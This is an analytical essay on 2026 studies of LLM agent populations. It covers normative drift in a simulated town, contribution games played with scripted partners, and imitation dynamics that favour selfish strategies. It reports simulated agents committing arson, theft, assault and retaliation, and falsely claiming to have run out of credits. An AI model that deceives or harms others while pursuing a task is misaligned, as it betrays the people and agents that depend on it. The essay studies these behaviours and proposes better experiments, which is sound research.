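Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's behaviour depends partly on the norms of the population around it, an effect they call normative drift. The table shows the share of each model's actions that broke the rules. The last column, calculated from the paper's counts, shows the rate among the other agents in the mixed world, which is roughly the norm each model could have absorbed.

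| Model | Among its own kind | In the mixed world | Other agents in the mixed world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Claude | 0% | 0.04% | 2.8% |

All four models moved in the direction normative drift predicts, but by very different amounts. Gemini moved about a fifth of the way toward the agents around it, Claude moved about a hundredth of the way, and Grok moved well past the agents around it. Claude's rate started at zero, so it could only stay the same or rise.

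Eight of the ten agents rarely broke the rules, so copying the majority would help explain the fall in Grok's violation rate. But the other two, Flora and Mira, lived among the same majority and committed 91% of the violations. Both used Gemini, as did a third agent, Anchor. Flora broke the rules in 7.8% of its actions and Anchor in 0.6%, a much larger difference than the 1.1-point change in Gemini's overall rate.

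Claude's increase comes from one agent, Kade, which threatened Flora once and stole from it twice on the tenth day. Flora had already burned down Kade's home twice and the shared library twice. This looks more like retaliation than a new norm, because Kade targeted only the agent that had harmed it. Nobody committed arson in the Claude-only world, so we don't know whether its agents would have retaliated too.

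The increase could also be due to chance. Kade took 1,826 actions in the Claude-only world, so if the other nine agents were about as active, the group took about 18,000. The two Claude agents in the mixed world had one such episode in 8,168 actions. At that rate, a group taking 18,000 actions would have no episodes about 11% of the time.

Retaliation may also explain part of Grok's fall. In the Grok-only world, one agent punched another within hours, the victim hit back at once, and chains of revenge continued until the population died out. Suppose that Grok agents start fights equally often in both worlds and choose their targets at random. Suppose also that only Grok agents hit back, and that they do so 90% of the time. Each unprovoked attack in the Grok-only world would then start a chain averaging ten attacks. In the mixed world, the average would be three, because seven of an attacker's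 nine possible targets don't hit back.

Grok's rate would then fall by 70% without any change in norms. Even if Grok agents almost always retaliated, this mechanism could reduce the rate by at most a factor of 4.5, but the actual fall was about tenfold. Something else must have contributed, such as chance, different opportunities or the influence of the other agents. The two rates also cover different periods, since the Grok-only world lasted only about four days.

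Crime in the mixed world rose quickly and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest this could reflect growing restraint, but Emergence AI reports that crime levelled off when seven of the agents died. One of the two main offenders, Mira, cast the deciding vote for its own removal. Crime could therefore have stopped rising because the most violent agents were gone, even if the others behaved as before.

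The deception results also count against the idea that Claude agents picked up bad habits from the others. Akkil and colleagues checked agents' statements against the record of credits. In the Claude-only world, they confirmed 18 cases in which agents falsely claimed to have run out of credits, more than in any other world. In the mixed world, they confirmed 12 deceptions of all kinds, none of them by Claude agents. On this measure, Claude agents behaved better in the mixed world, though this may also be chance, because the 18 cases came from only a few episodes.

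### How to separate influence from circumstances

To test whether agents absorb norms, an experimenter would have to vary what an agent sees separately from what happens to it. One Claude agent could watch scripted residents steal from and attack one another but never become a victim. Another could lose its home to an accidental fire in a peaceful town. A third could be a victim of arson and also see other crimes, and a fourth could experience neither. The experimenter would replace any resident that died, so that every agent had the same number of neighbours and opportunities.

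If agents absorb norms, just watching crimes should raise an agent's own crime rate. If they retaliate, they should act mainly against whoever harmed them. Moving each agent to a peaceful town afterward would also help distinguish the two, because an absorbed norm should persist for a while even with no one to retaliate against.

Each condition would also need many runs, because agents in the same world affect one another and so are not independent observations. For example, if watching crimes raised the share of worlds in which a Claude agent breaks the rules from 10% to 50%, the experimenter would need about 20 worlds per condition to have a good chance of detecting the increase.

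*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) used scripted partners in a much shorter experiment. Six players start with 40 units each and put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120 units, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with a known probability. An equal share of the target is 20 units per player, or 2 per round.

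The experimenters placed one language-model agent with five partners who either all gave 4 units every time or all gave nothing. An agent that adopted its partners' norm would give close to 40 units in the first case and close to zero in the second.

| Model | Units given among copies of itself | With partners who always gave 4 | With partners who gave nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21 | 15 | 8 |
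| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20 | 11 | 14 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 20 | 5 | 9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18 | 20 | 30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 35 | 33 | 31 |

The figures in the second column are averages at 10% and 90% risk. Claude, Gemini and GPT gave less with stingy partners, as norm absorption predicts, but they also gave less with generous ones. A simpler explanation for both results is that any contribution was wasted, because generous partners filled the pool by themselves after six rounds and stingy partners made the target impossible to reach. Qwen gave the most when its partners gave nothing, which is the opposite of copying them.

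Partners therefore affected how most of the models behaved, but mainly by changing what a contribution could achieve. Ten rounds of a contribution game can't rule out that norms spread slowly through a town, but they show that a change in behaviour around new partners is not enough to prove that norms have spread.

### Copying users who earn more

Behaviour can also spread because people switch to AI assistants that seem to serve their owners better. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users who each had an assistant built on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini. Each user gave their assistant a Collective or Selfish attitude. Each model had written 512 strategies for each attitude and game, first in words and then in code, and each assistant followed one of its model's strategies.

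The assistants played three games of 20 rounds each. They could see how many players had cooperated in the previous round, but not which ones.

| Game | The cooperative action | The selfish action | Best outcome for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Give up 1 point, which doubles and goes to all players in equal parts | Keep the point | Everyone cooperates |
| Collective risk | Give up 1 point; everyone gets 2 points if at least half the players do this | Keep the point | Exactly half cooperate |
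| Common resource | Take half of an equal share of the stock and leave the rest to regrow | Take the whole share | Everyone cooperates until the last round |

After every four games, each user i looked at a random other user j and copied that user's model and attitude with this probability:

p = 1 / [1 + e^(−β(π_j − π_i))]

Here π_i and π_j are the two users' payoffs, on a scale from 0 to 1, and β determines how strongly payoffs affect copying. Willis and colleagues set β to 1. A user then copies an equally successful user half the time, and the largest possible difference in payoffs raises this only to 73%, so copying depends on payoffs but is not far from random.

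A user can see another's model, attitude and approximate payoff but not their strategy, so a user who copies another gets a new strategy of the same type. All users are imitators, and the only other source of change is a 0.25% chance per generation that a user's model changes at random, with the same chance for their attitude. Together, these random changes affect two or three of the 512 users in each generation.

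Willis and colleagues ran 100 simulations of 2,000 generations for each game and group size. The table shows averages from the last 100 generations. A group payoff of 0% is the worst possible total for the game and 100% is the best.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Group payoff, groups of 4 | Group payoff, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
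| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

In groups of 64, Selfish users took over in all three games and payoffs collapsed. Groups of four did much better, although most users were still Selfish in two of the games.

### Why copying success can make everyone poorer

In a public goods game with 64 players, for example, a player who contributes a point gets back only 2/64, or about 0.03 points. A player who stops contributing gains 0.97 points a round, while the other 63 together lose 1.97. Anyone comparing two members of the group will see that the one who keeps the point earns more. But if everyone copies that player, each of them earns 1 point a round instead of 2.

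Weak copying is enough to produce this result. Suppose some users always contribute and others never do. In groups of 64, non-contributors are ahead by 0.33 on a payoff scale from 0 to 1. A contributor who looks at a non-contributor copies them 58% of the time, while a non-contributor who looks at a contributor copies them 42% of the time. At these rates, the share of non-contributors grows from 10% to 90% in about 27 generations.

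Willis and colleagues suggest that groups of four do better because some happen to contain only Collective users, and these groups earn a lot. If 40% of users are Collective, a Collective user's three partners are all Collective 6% of the time. With 63 partners, this almost never happens.

Lucky groupings cannot be the whole explanation. In random groups of four, a player who always contributes earns an average of 0.5 points less per round than one who never does, whatever the mix of users. The simulations also gave almost the same results when users played 16 games per generation instead of four, which should have evened out much of the luck.

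A more likely explanation is that many of the strategies contribute only if enough others did so in the previous round. In a group of four, one player who stops can cause the others to stop too, which lowers the selfish player's own payoff later in the game. In a group of 64, one player hardly changes the number of contributors.

The same attitude also produced different behavior in different models. In the common resource game, 84% of users in groups of four ended up with Gemini, about half of them with its Selfish strategies. These strategies preserved the resource well in small groups, so the group payoff stayed high. Groups of 64 reached only half of the possible payoff range, even when they used only Gemini's Collective strategies.

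The simulations leave out brand loyalty and the trouble of switching, and the strategies can't be revised during a game. Willis and colleagues therefore present the results as showing which way imitation pushes a population, not as a forecast. Larger groups also did worse when β was four times higher or lower.

### One group or many

Huynh and colleagues applied the same imitation formula to their five models, using payoffs measured in games between pairs of models. They calculated which model would spread in a population of six agents that all play together, and in a population of 30 that play in random groups of six. New models enter so rarely that each one either takes over or disappears before the next arrives.

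In the population of six, the calculation favoured Qwen, the model that contributed least compared with the others in its group. Qwen usually gives 2 units a round for nine rounds and nothing in the last. Suppose it always does this and plays with five Gemini agents that each always give 20 units over the game. The pool reaches 118, just short of the target. If the risk of catastrophe is 90%, Qwen has a 10% chance of keeping its remaining 22 units, so it earns 2.2 on average, while each Gemini agent earns 2.0. If Qwen had given 2 more units, all six would have earned 20.

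Qwen has lowered its own payoff by almost 90%, but it still earns the most in its group, so the others tend to copy it. Imitators in Schipper's market outperform optimisers in a similar way, because imitators copy whoever is ahead, regardless of how much anyone could have earned.

In a larger population, some Gemini agents play in groups without Qwen and earn the full 20 units. The table shows the average payoffs when one agent is Qwen and the rest are Gemini.

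| Population | Qwen's payoff | Average payoff of the Gemini agents |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| 30 | 2.2 | 16.9 |

In this example, one extra agent is enough to reverse the order. The real models were less consistent, and five Gemini agents with one Qwen agent reached the target in 11 of 30 games. But Huynh and colleagues also found that the favoured model changed at a population of seven or eight. With 30 agents, selection favoured Gemini when the risk was 50% or 90%. At 10% risk, where a group does best by contributing nothing, selection favoured Qwen in both populations.

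At 90% risk, groups made up of the models that selection favoured in the population of six would reach the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if someone picked a model at random.

These results depend on how strongly agents respond to payoffs. When another agent earns 2 units more, an agent in this calculation copies it 88% of the time, a much stronger response than in the simulations by Willis and colleagues. The favoured models changed when the response was weak or when one of the five models was left out. The calculation is based on ten games per combination of models at each risk level, and no agent copied another during those games.

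Willis and colleagues kept the population at 512 and changed the number of players in each game, and larger groups did worse. Huynh and colleagues kept six players in each game and found that a larger population did better. The two results are compatible, because having more players per game makes each contribution less important, while having more groups lets a cooperative group's success count against the low earnings of a group that failed.

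Having several groups is not enough by itself to sustain cooperation, which still collapsed with 512 users in eight groups of 64. Having several groups helps in the six-player game because one missing contribution can ruin the whole group, including the player who withheld it, whereas in the large public goods game a player who withholds a contribution still comes out ahead.

Selection can also act on whole groups. Huynh and colleagues cite a June 2026 study by Celiktemel and colleagues in which agents' instructions evolved. The agents stopped cooperating when selection favoured successful individuals, but remained cooperative when it favoured successful groups.

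### Varying the share of copying agents

None of these 2026 experiments varies the share of imitators over a long run. Emergence World has no designated imitators, and every user in the simulations by Willis and colleagues is an imitator.

The closest experiment varies the share of agents that act at random. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) had about 600 language-model agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. Each agent saw its neighbours' last choices and payoffs. When 20% of the agents chose at random, the ups and downs in cooperation matched those of human players more closely. But the random agents were not explorers, because they learned nothing from their choices, and the aim was to reproduce human behaviour rather than to improve the group's results.

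A natural next step would be to add explorers to the simulations by Willis and colleagues, so that some users try each model and attitude for themselves instead of copying. In Rogers's model, such agents help the group by discovering what currently works. They would probably not help in the public goods game with 64 players, because a user who tested both attitudes would also find that Selfish earns a higher payoff. The imitators in that game already have accurate information about individual payoffs, and the group suffers because they act on it.
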